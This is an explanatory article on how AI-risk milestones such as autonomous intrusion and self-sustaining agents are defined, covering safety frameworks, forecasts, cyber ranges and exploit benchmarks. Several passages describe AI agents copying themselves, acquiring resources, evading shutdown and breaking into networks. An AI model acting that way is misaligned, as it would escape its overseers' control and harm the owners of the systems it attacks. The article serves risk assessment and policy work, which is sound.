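# Critical milestones for AI risk: how thresholds such as autonomous intrusion and self-sustaining agents are defined

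## What a milestone for AI risk is

A critical milestone for AI risk is a defined capability or event that people treat as marking a change in how dangerous AI systems are. Companies use milestones to decide when a new system needs stronger safeguards, governments have begun to write them into agreements and laws, and researchers build tests to check whether a system has reached one. The two most common examples are autonomous intrusion, in which an AI system breaks into a computer system without a human directing the steps, and the self-sustaining agent, which obtains the computing power and money it needs to keep running and replaces lost copies of itself, all without human help.

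Milestones need definitions because short descriptions of them are ambiguous. For example, "an AI can hack into a company" and "an AI has hacked into a company" sound similar but require different evidence. Evidence for the first claim usually comes from a test. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) rely on a test that records how far an AI gets through a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They call it the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack unaided, but note that it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The second claim requires evidence that an intruder entered a working network without the owner's permission, and that an AI rather than a person chose the steps.

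Neither claim implies the other, as simple arithmetic shows. Anterola and colleagues model the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. The expected number of break-ins is N × P, and a laboratory test bears mainly on P. If a very capable system would succeed in half of its attempts, but its developer has kept it in-house and nobody has used it in an attack, then N is zero and there are no break-ins. If a poor system succeeds once in a thousand attempts and criminals run it ten thousand times, about ten companies get hacked.

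The two sentences also set no conditions on which AI did it, what tools it used, who picked the target, or how well the company had defended itself. Even a company that had left a password on a public web page would count.

### The basic terms

A model is a trained program. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, which are usually many billions of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so it matters a great deal who has a copy.

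An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness (many authors write "scaffolding"). A harness can be very simple. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 before its release using a short loop that let the model run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. Since a better harness can get better results from the same weights, a claim that a model cannot do something is a claim about that model in a particular harness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, as the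 thing whose risk should be assessed.

Capability means what a system can do when it tries or is told to. Propensity means how often it attempts something without being told to. An evaluation is a structured test of either. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its scheme of safety testing on this distinction, with one set of evaluations for whether a model could cause extreme harm and another for whether it tends to use its abilities that way. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its training has given it the wrong aims. There is a practical case for this caution, because a tester can demonstrate a capability by producing it once but can't prove that a model will never misbehave, however many well-behaved runs they observe.

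A safety framework, finally, is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

### Thresholds, events, forecasts and red lines

People use "milestone", "threshold" and "red line" almost interchangeably. The words cover four different things, which call for different evidence and have different consequences.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that obliges somebody to act once a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set an early one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed tasks related to surviving and gathering resources without human help. A model with a 50% success rate across the list would count as showing "autonomous replication in the lab", and Anthropic would then have to provide tighter security and more intensive testing before release. A model can cross such a threshold without anything happening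 outside the laboratory. Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make them safe to use.

An event milestone is an incident that happened to someone on a particular date. The first break-in by an agent that no human was steering would be one, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a candidate. The evidence for such a milestone comes from logs and forensic work rather than test scores. Events are persuasive because nobody can dismiss them as artificial. However, they become milestones only after the harm, or at least the trespass, has occurred, and if nobody detects an intrusion, the milestone passes unreported. A single event can also be a fluke, if a weak agent happens to find an unsecured system.

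For forecasters, a milestone is a question that somebody can settle by a stated date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports an example in which forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting laboratory problems until after 2030. When researchers ran the test, AI already matched those teams. Grey and Segerie take this as a sign that experts underestimate the pace of progress in their own fields. They also warn that such tests leave out many of the complications of real laboratory work, so it is hard to know how much the danger of a biological weapon had grown. A forecasting target can be precise and correctly resolved but still be weak evidence about risk, and nobody is obliged to act when it resolves.

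A red line marks what must not be done. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to arms control, where bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat certain risks as intolerable in themselves rather than something to manage. The campaign group ControlAI proposes one such line for AI, asking that a British regulator prohibit "unauthorised replication" by AI systems. A rule like this needs someone who is bound by it and someone to enforce it. AI researchers disagree about whether such rules would work. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one former employee of a leading laboratory described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

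Mixing these up can mislead readers. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers asked AI systems to copy themselves under test conditions, and in some runs the systems succeeded. This is a serious result about capability, but the title suggests a broken prohibition. Copying on request is different from spreading against anybody's rules.

### History: the tests of 2023 and the promises of 2024

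The idea of a risk milestone took its present shape in 2023. ARC gave early versions of GPT-4 tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server, and found the model ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The finding was preliminary because ARC could not train the model further for the tasks and did not have access to the final version. Later that year its testing team, ARC Evals (now the separate nonprofit METR), published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The paper described a threshold called autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning that an agent can, unaided, gather resources, copy itself and cope with obstacles. An agent could meet the threshold without stealing its own weights. The agents tested completed only the easiest tasks. Developers adopted the same kind of test, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*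 (2024) reports that the model scored 0% over 100 trials, although it completed some of the intermediate steps.

Company policies followed within months. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models from Low to Critical. A model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction counted as Critical. Google DeepMind also had a framework by May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul committed to do the same, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A day later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024),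 ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union committed to help identify such thresholds. They named a "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, including by replicating without human permission, as one possible source of severe risk. Companies have since rewritten their policies, and version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in April 2026.

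Many people called the Seoul thresholds red lines, including Computer Weekly in its headline *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* and Beth Barnes, the head of METR, in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The term fits only when no safeguard can keep a model's risk below the threshold, in which case the companies agreed not to develop or deploy the model at all. Otherwise, they agreed that a model over a threshold needs safeguards. The commitments don't specify where any threshold should lie, but the full text, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, describes how companies should set them. Companies should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, keep to the relevant international agreements, explain how they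 decided, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note adds that it "should be possible to assess" whether a company's model has breached a threshold.

### Why intrusion and self-sustenance

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities in 2023, including deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. The last two have become the standard examples because both undermine the usual ways people keep control of software.

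An agent that breaks into a network acts directly on other people's machines, whereas a model that gives harmful advice acts only through the person who reads the advice. The agent can read the data on those machines, use their computing power and move on to other systems. Its developer doesn't own the machines or see what happens on them, and the developer's permissions and monitoring apply only within its own network. This is true whether a criminal told the agent to break in or it did so without instructions from anyone.

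A developer cannot switch off a self-sustaining agent. Normally, a developer can stop a model by cutting off access to it or shutting down the servers that hold its weights, but both measures require control of every copy. Neither works on a copy that runs on someone else's hardware and pays for it with money it has earned or stolen. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023 for placing survival in the wild at its Critical level, saying that controlling such a model "would be very difficult" and that it might adapt to attempts to shut it down. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* adds that copies outside human control could spend their resources on further training or a better harness, so tests run before release would no longer give an upper bound on their abilities.

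Grey and Segerie go further and describe a "point of no return", after which people could not restore oversight. Copying alone is not enough to support that conclusion. An agent that installs itself on a rented server disappears if it cannot pay the next bill, and cloud companies, network owners and police can all hunt for copies. Grey and Segerie expect the copies to win because those that hide and earn best will outlast the others. This argument from selection depends on enough copies surviving the early hunt for selection to take effect.

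The two capabilities also reinforce each other. Shevlane and colleagues include breaking out of the local environment through a software flaw in their description of self-proliferation, and they mention ransomware as a possible way to pay for cloud computing. An agent that is good at intrusion may be able to use machines it has broken into instead of renting them.

### High bars and low bars

The words "strict" and "lenient" often cause minor confusion in arguments about where a threshold should lie. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would leave any company free to adopt "stricter" thresholds, meaning thresholds that trigger earlier. But a strict definition of self-replication requires more of the agent, perhaps that it steal its own weights as well as install them, so a threshold based on it triggers later.

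The bar for a milestone is too high if people declare the milestone only after the danger has arrived, and too low if they declare it for systems that pose little danger. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's Critical thresholds of 2023 "seem too high", and that the autonomy threshold for the risk level OpenAI calls "High" did too. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried about bars set too low, fearing that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development".

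OpenAI has lowered one of its thresholds, as Mowshowitz wanted. In 2023, one of the two ways a model could reach its Critical level for cyberattacks was to find and exploit unknown flaws, unaided, "across all software projects". The April 2025 version, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, requires this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". That is a lower threshold because a model can do this in many systems well before it can do it in all software.

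## The parts of a usable definition

OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cyberattacks by changing the target, meaning the software that a model must be able to defeat. The target is one of seven settings in the definition of a milestone for AI agents:

- who starts the action, a person or the agent itself
- what help people may give along the way
- what the target or task is
- how often the agent must succeed
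- how much time it has
- how much it may spend
- what evidence counts

If a definition leaves a setting blank, whoever judges the milestone has to fill it in later, and two judges may fill it in differently. For a 2023 forecasting project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and eleven sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, and asked for probabilities on 37 questions. One question was whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior". An AI that "Autonomously engages in hacking/cyber attacks" would qualify. They gave no target, success rate or budget for this item, so a failed guess at one password seems to count as much as a month-long campaign against a power company.

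### How one setting moves the date

Changing who starts the action can postpone a milestone indefinitely. Another question in the project was whether AI models would become able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A moderator suggested to one of the sceptics a version in which somebody asks an AI to do something harmless, such as book a table for dinner, and the AI starts copying itself and gathering resources along the way. This version concerns propensity rather than capability, and a model could have the ability for years without ever using it unasked.

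The amount of human help matters most where people and AI share the work. In the same project, an AI would count as "responsible for" solving a famous mathematical problem if prompts to it had produced the key pieces of the solution. That rule would allow a mathematician to steer the AI at every step. If the rule prohibited steering, the milestone could be reached later, but not earlier.

A single word can change what a red line prohibits. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a red line proposed by an international group of scientists, that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, the "and" requires both, so a system that improves itself crosses the line as soon as people stop helping, even if they approve every change. If approval alone were enough, AI systems could comply for years while managers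 approved work they no longer understood.

The required success rate and the choice of task have large, quantifiable effects on when a model reaches a milestone. METR, the testing nonprofit, rates models by their "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert five hours. It does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones, so requiring 90% success shortens its horizon and delays any milestone set at a fixed task length.

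In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies that horizons double about every five months. A change of setting that halves the measured horizon would then delay a milestone by about five months, and a change that cuts the horizon to an eighth would delay the milestone by about fifteen. The delays may be shorter, because a month later, in *I Underestimated AI Capabilities (Again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra judged the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

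The choice of task can matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks, if the results are easy and inexpensive to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 2,000 working hours a year, even one year is more than eighty times Cotra's 24 hours. The two forecasts come from different people at different times, so the task can't explain the whole gap. But the choice of task matters for defining intrusion, because an intruder can often tell straight away whether a step has worked, and horizons for intrusion may therefore be longer than for software tasks that are harder to check.

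Time limits can change what a milestone means as well as when it arrives. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the computing power needed for the best result on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month. The median probability was 15% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics. The window is short because such a sudden gain would suggest that AI had found extraordinary ways to improve its own efficiency, whereas the same fall over several years would be much less surprising.

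Time and money also affect the chance of success, because they limit how many attempts an agent can make. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. A definition that requires success "half the time" is therefore incomplete unless it states how many attempts the agent gets.

Cotra agrees that a precise prediction needs a maximum budget but doesn't expect the exact figure to matter much, because an AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. In unclear cases, Cotra sets the budget at about what a human would cost. This rule is sensible for organising a child's birthday party, one of Cotra's test tasks, but less safe for intrusion, where one success can be worth millions to the attacker and a government may be funding the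 attempt.

Finally, if a milestone requires public evidence, it may be recorded some time after the capability exists, depending partly on when a company chooses to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Whether a milestone has been met can also depend on who judges it. One of the 2023 forecasters complained that answers to a question about AI goals were so sensitive to "what counts/who's judging" that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

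### Criteria for a good milestone

A definition can have every setting filled in and still describe something that doesn't matter. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to require real intelligence, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never measured intelligence after all. Chess went this way. A milestone that escapes the cycle has to meet four criteria:

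- It is clear, and people can easily check whether it has happened.
- It marks something important, such as progress on a crucial ability or an effect on society.
- It measures the thing people care about directly, without a stand-in.
- Nobody can meet it through a trick or a fluke.

Many popular milestones are not clear enough. Definitions of artificial general intelligence often use phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks", which Cotra objects to in Planned Obsolescence because people interpret them in very different ways. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to write a more exact version of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" before anyone could score it. Redwood gave its version about a 6% chance of coming true.

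Stand-ins fail because a good test for people may be a poor one for machines. A person who passes the bar exam can usually learn to practise law, but GPT-4 passed it without the memory, sustained reasoning or factual accuracy that legal work requires. Exams and games are narrow and supply all the relevant information, which makes them easy to mark but also easier for a machine than the job itself. One remedy is to test real work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher picks three tasks that Epoch staff have done and tries to get the best current agents to do them.

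Any milestone defined as the first time an AI does something can be met by a fluke. A program called Racter "wrote" a book published in 1984, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, but the text was close to nonsense and attracted readers mainly because a computer had produced it. An agent could make its first unaided contribution to a public software project by correcting a spelling mistake. A better milestone would require the agent to resolve a set share of a random sample of open requests from many projects. Another advantage is that this score can rise gradually, although scores on some benchmarks have jumped so abruptly that they worked more like a pass or fail.

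Even a good real-world measure of AI progress can become unreliable as people put AI to use. Once AI can handle the easy requests, somebody will use it to clear them, leaving only the hard ones, so measured progress could stall while the models improve. Network security has the same problem, because owners who use AI to find and fix their simplest flaws make an "ordinary defended network" a harder target than it was a year earlier.

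The number of milestones an AI has passed is also a misleading measure of how close it is to passing the rest. An AI could pass several at once because they all depend on programming, without any progress on long-term memory or other missing abilities.

For intrusion and self-copying, the criteria conflict. The most direct test of whether an agent can spread by breaking into other people's servers is to let it try, which would be dangerous, illegal and unethical. Researchers have to use stand-ins for this test, so they need to be especially careful about what those include.

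### Two readings of "avoiding being deactivated"

The 2023 question about copying and shutdown shows how much one loose phrase can matter. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every worried participant with every sceptic, making 121 pairs, and calculated which question's answer would most reduce each pair's disagreement. The two versions of this question together came first for 49 pairs, and no other question came first for more than seven. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* explains that sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of danger, while the worried group would become somewhat less concerned if years passed without one.

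The question resolves as yes only if METR or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The notes explain the last requirement as the ability to resist shutdown attempts outside a controlled environment, which could cover two very different feats.

It could mean that an agent rents computers from several cloud companies, pays in several ways and keeps a copy of itself with each. If one company closes an account, the surviving copies start a replacement elsewhere. Or it could mean that an agent breaks into secured private computing clusters and runs in a decentralised way across them.

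The cloud version requires money, accounts and software that replaces any copy that stops running. Businesses already use such software to keep websites online. The cluster version requires breaking into each cluster, hiding from the people who run it, and operating on machines that weren't set up for the purpose. That last part is a serious obstacle for leading models, which developers build for specialised hardware and server arrangements. Humans would need a team of engineers for the job, and it is much harder than either of the question's other two requirements. An agent could probably manage the cloud version well before the cluster version, so two evaluators using different versions could test the same model and correctly report opposite answers.

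The question also doesn't specify the opponent. Evading a cloud company's fraud department is very different from evading an army. Cotra's definition of "unrecoverable loss of control", from the January 2026 predictions, does specify one, requiring that the AI systems withstand "even highly-coordinated efforts by the US military" to destroy or recapture them. Cotra gave that a 0.5% chance by the end of 2026.

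Some forecasters noticed the problem. One wrote that the answer "varies massively" with what counts as resisting shutdown. The worried group's median was 40% when people spent about ten minutes on the question and 25% when they spent about an hour on a slightly different wording, while the sceptics' median stayed at 1%. The extra time may explain the drop just as well as the new wording does. A sceptic pointed out that models might meet all three requirements "only barely", and that the question requires only that models be able to do these things in the wild, even if none has done them.

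Rosenberg and colleagues specified the evidence in some detail. They would accept research papers, official reports or reliable news, and tests that closely simulate real conditions could count. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would determine what most evaluators believed. But these rules don't reduce the ambiguity. A sceptic who had the cluster version in mind would have little reason to change their view if the question were answered yes based on the cloud version.

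### Cotra's grades of automation

Cotra gives the vague phrase "full automation of AI research" a numerical threshold. AI meets it if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow the company's rate of progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and notes that a different one would make the milestone more or less extreme. In January 2026, Cotra put the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of the year at 10%.

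A later post in Planned Obsolescence extends the idea to three grades of automation, which apply to any sector of the economy. H is the percentage by which output would fall without any humans, and M is the percentage by which it would fall without any machines.

- Adequacy arrives when H first drops below 100%. Machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- Parity arrives when H first drops below M, so that losing the humans does less damage than losing the machines.
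- Supremacy arrives when H first drops below zero, so that output rises when the humans leave.

Farming shows why H and M need separate measurements. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, so M is very high. But the machines would stand idle without people, so H is 100% and farming has not even reached adequacy. The two figures can total more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program. Cotra places the test for full automation of AI research, H below 25%, somewhat beyond parity.

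Cotra applies the grades to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment, power plants and everything else that AI systems need to run. Cotra expects research adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy up to one more. If "a couple" means two, the answer to "when will AI automate AI research?" could be two, four or five years, depending on which milestone is meant.

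A precise definition matters more as a milestone gets closer. When the milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can, as Cotra puts it, "easily double or triple your median forecast", whereas three extra years would hardly change a forecast of fifty years.

Cotra expects the production grades to follow research supremacy, mostly as companies spread AI and robots through the supply chain. Production supremacy is well beyond Cotra's separate milestone of a self-sufficient AI population. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggests weaker versions that change only how much human help is allowed, based on how many people the AI systems would still need and how much those people would have to know.

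Other forecasters use similar tests for narrower tasks. The "Automated Coder" in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone marks parity with humans in only one part of AI research. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research gave the full automation of AI research a little under a 30% chance by the end of 2028.

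The main weakness of all these definitions is that it is hard to get evidence that a threshold has been met. No company will fire its researchers to measure H, so somebody has to estimate it. Adequacy is especially hard to observe, because nobody would hand research over to AI systems as soon as the systems were barely able to do it. The thought experiment does make disagreements clearer, since two people who give different dates for "H below 25%" disagree about the future rather than about the meaning of "automation".

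### An illustrative definition of autonomous intrusion

The following definition is an illustration, with numbers chosen only to show what a complete version looks like:

> An AI agent breaks into the working network of an organisation that has not agreed to it. A person may start the agent and tell it which organisation to break into, but after that no human suggests, corrects or approves any step. The organisation installs security updates promptly and has staff watching for intruders. The agent gets past at least two separate protections and reaches data or controls reserved for staff. One success is enough, if it comes within 30 days and the computing costs no more than a human team would charge for the same job. An independent investigator confirms all of this from the agent's and the network's logs.

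The requirement for two protections excludes the case of the company that left its password on a public web page. The table compares this definition with an easier and a harder variant. All three are illustrations.

| Setting | Easier variant | Main definition | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A person may order the break-in | A person may order the break-in | Nobody asks for a break-in; the agent turns to it during another task |
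| Human help | A person may approve steps and answer questions, but not suggest steps | None after the start | None after the start |
| Target | A working network or a realistic test copy, with or without staff on watch | A working, defended network whose owner has not agreed | The same as the main definition |
| Success | Once | Once | At three separate organisations within a year |
| Time | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days for each organisation |
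| Cost | No limit | No more than a human team would charge | No more than a human team would charge, for each organisation |
| Evidence | The agent's logs | Both sets of logs and an independent investigator | The same as the main definition, for each organisation |

Any set of events that meets the harder variant also meets the main definition, and any set that meets the main definition also meets the easier variant. The easier milestone therefore can't arrive after the harder one. The gap between them has no upper limit, because the harder variant depends on propensity as well as capability. A very capable agent that breaks in only on request would never meet it.

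A real autonomous intrusion could fail to meet the main definition for lack of evidence. A criminal who runs an agent has a strong incentive to delete its logs, and without them an investigator may be unable to show that no human chose the steps.

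## Autonomous intrusion: from assisted hacking to unaided campaigns

AI use in hacking ranges from a chatbot that answers a hacker's questions to an agent that spies on a ministry for six months without supervision. This range can be divided into five stages, which differ in how much people do, how strong the defences are, whether the agent needs a flaw that nobody knew about, and how long it has to keep going.

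| Rung | What people do | Defences | Flaws | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Carry out every step, using a model's answers and code | Any | Any | Minutes per question |
| Directed intrusion | Assign the work and step in along the way, while an agent does most of it | Any | Usually known ones | Hours to days |
| Unaided break-in to a test machine | Start the agent | Weak | Known ones, or ones that testers planted | Hours |
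| Unaided break-in to a defended live system | Start the agent and perhaps name the target | Prompt updates and staff on watch | The owner has fixed most known flaws, so the agent needs a new one or a mistake by the owner | Hours to days |
| Unaided campaign | Set a goal at most | Strong, with defenders who respond | Several, including new ones where necessary | Weeks or months |

The main definition of autonomous intrusion given earlier corresponds to the break-in to a defended live system.

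The rungs are not strictly ordered by difficulty. In a directed intrusion, an agent may operate inside a well-guarded bank because a skilled person handled the hard parts. At the next rung, the agent works without that person, but most of the defences are gone too. Several recent cases fall between rungs because an agent apparently broke into a live system unaided, but the owner had left a known flaw unfixed.

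A milestone that required the use of a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, would miss many damaging attacks. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that most attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the group thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit flaws that a published fix has just revealed than to search for new ones.

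### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, describes the highest level of autonomous intrusion in detail. The paper, published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls a system at this level a HACCA. A HACCA must be able to start and carry out sustained operations against well-defended networks without human supervision, and to do at least as much as ten experienced hackers could in several months with up to $1 million.

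That minimum comes from a five-level scale developed at RAND, an American research organisation. The lowest level is one amateur with $1,000 and a few days, and the highest is a leading state that puts up to 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation. Ee and colleagues chose the middle level because they think that is where opportunistic break-ins give way to campaigns that can do serious damage. One of their examples is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company.

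A HACCA needs offensive capabilities to break into a well-defended network, move through it in several stages and stay hidden for weeks or longer. It also needs operational capabilities to keep operating, which include setting up computers, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating many copies of itself, evading shutdown and adapting to what defenders do.

The definition sets a very high bar because it includes operational skills. An agent could spend months inside a victim's network, choosing every step of the attack, while a criminal gang rented the servers, paid the bills and restarted the agent whenever somebody shut it down. The victim would hardly notice the gang's help, but the agent would have only some of the operational skills required.

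Ee and colleagues suggest 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs become feasible. They took a one-month task, or about 192 working hours, as a rough stand-in for a campaign, and calculated when AI would succeed at such tasks half the time. They did this twice, with different starting points:

- For operational skills they used software engineering. METR had measured a 50% time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. Reaching 192 hours takes log₂(192 ÷ 6.57) ≈ 4.9 doublings, which gives late 2028.
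- For offensive skills they used hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes, probably measured around mid-2025, and a doubling time of about eight months. This takes 7.2 doublings and gives the second quarter of 2030.

The calculation assumes that both trends continue and that the tasks represent the work of a campaign reasonably well. Ee and colleagues themselves doubt the second assumption, because the tasks don't cover long-term secrecy, coordination between many agents or an opponent who fights back. The calculation also assumes that a one-month horizon is enough for a campaign. If six months were required, the dates would move to between 2030 and early 2032.

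The 50% success rate could make the forecast too early, because some steps, such as taking data out of a network without setting off an alarm, allow only one attempt. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2's horizon fell to 55 minutes, and starting from there would move the software date from late 2028 to mid-2030. The forecast could also be too late, because an attacker can often retry easily and needs only an occasional success, so a system could be dangerous well before it is reliable.

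### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers build for an agent to attack. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

Results improved within weeks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in the earlier round that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes. The models could use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces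 of text that a model reads and writes), and the institute thought a higher limit would probably have improved the results.

Neither range tests a whole intrusion. Both networks were undefended, and the agent began with access to them. The scores therefore measure how well a model moves through a network once it is inside, not whether it could have got in.

The institute's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6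 Sol failed every attempt.

The lack of a planted route in Zero Energy matters more than the models' perfect score. When testers plant a route, they guarantee that a solution exists and may unintentionally make it the kind of puzzle that models have practised. Here the models found attack paths that nobody had planted, which is much closer to what a real intruder has to do. The result ranks above the break-in to a weak test machine but below the break-in to a defended live system, because the network was still a simulation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the institute's harder ranges, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

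### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the narrower skill of turning a software flaw into a working attack. A flaw may only make a program crash, and an attacker has to turn that crash into control of the program, which is difficult even for specialists.

The benchmark contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each one, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had two hours and one attempt. To succeed, it had to run code that the system should have forbidden, and prove it by reading a secret it could not otherwise access. A second AI agent then checked whether the first had used the assigned flaw. For the main results, the researchers switched off the standard protections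 that make such attacks harder. They then switched them back on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Read the secret through any flaw | Used the assigned flaw | Still succeeded with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

None of the other four models solved more than 15 tasks through the assigned flaw, and none of those solutions got past the protections. The protections work, stopping about 70% of Mythos Preview's successful attacks and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. But defenders have spent decades developing them, and a model released in spring 2026 could sometimes get past them within two hours.

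The first column is relevant to whether agents can find flaws themselves. Mythos Preview reached the secret through a flaw other than the assigned one in 69 of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. In a few cases it decided the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched for a new one. This doesn't prove that the models discovered zero-days, because the benchmark uses old versions of software and the models may have already known about other flaws in them.

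The scores probably understate what the models could do. With six hours for each task, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks throughout, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 after half an hour. A score of 157 out of 898 is also better than it looks, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. All the models and runs together solved 239.

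### The forecast nine months later

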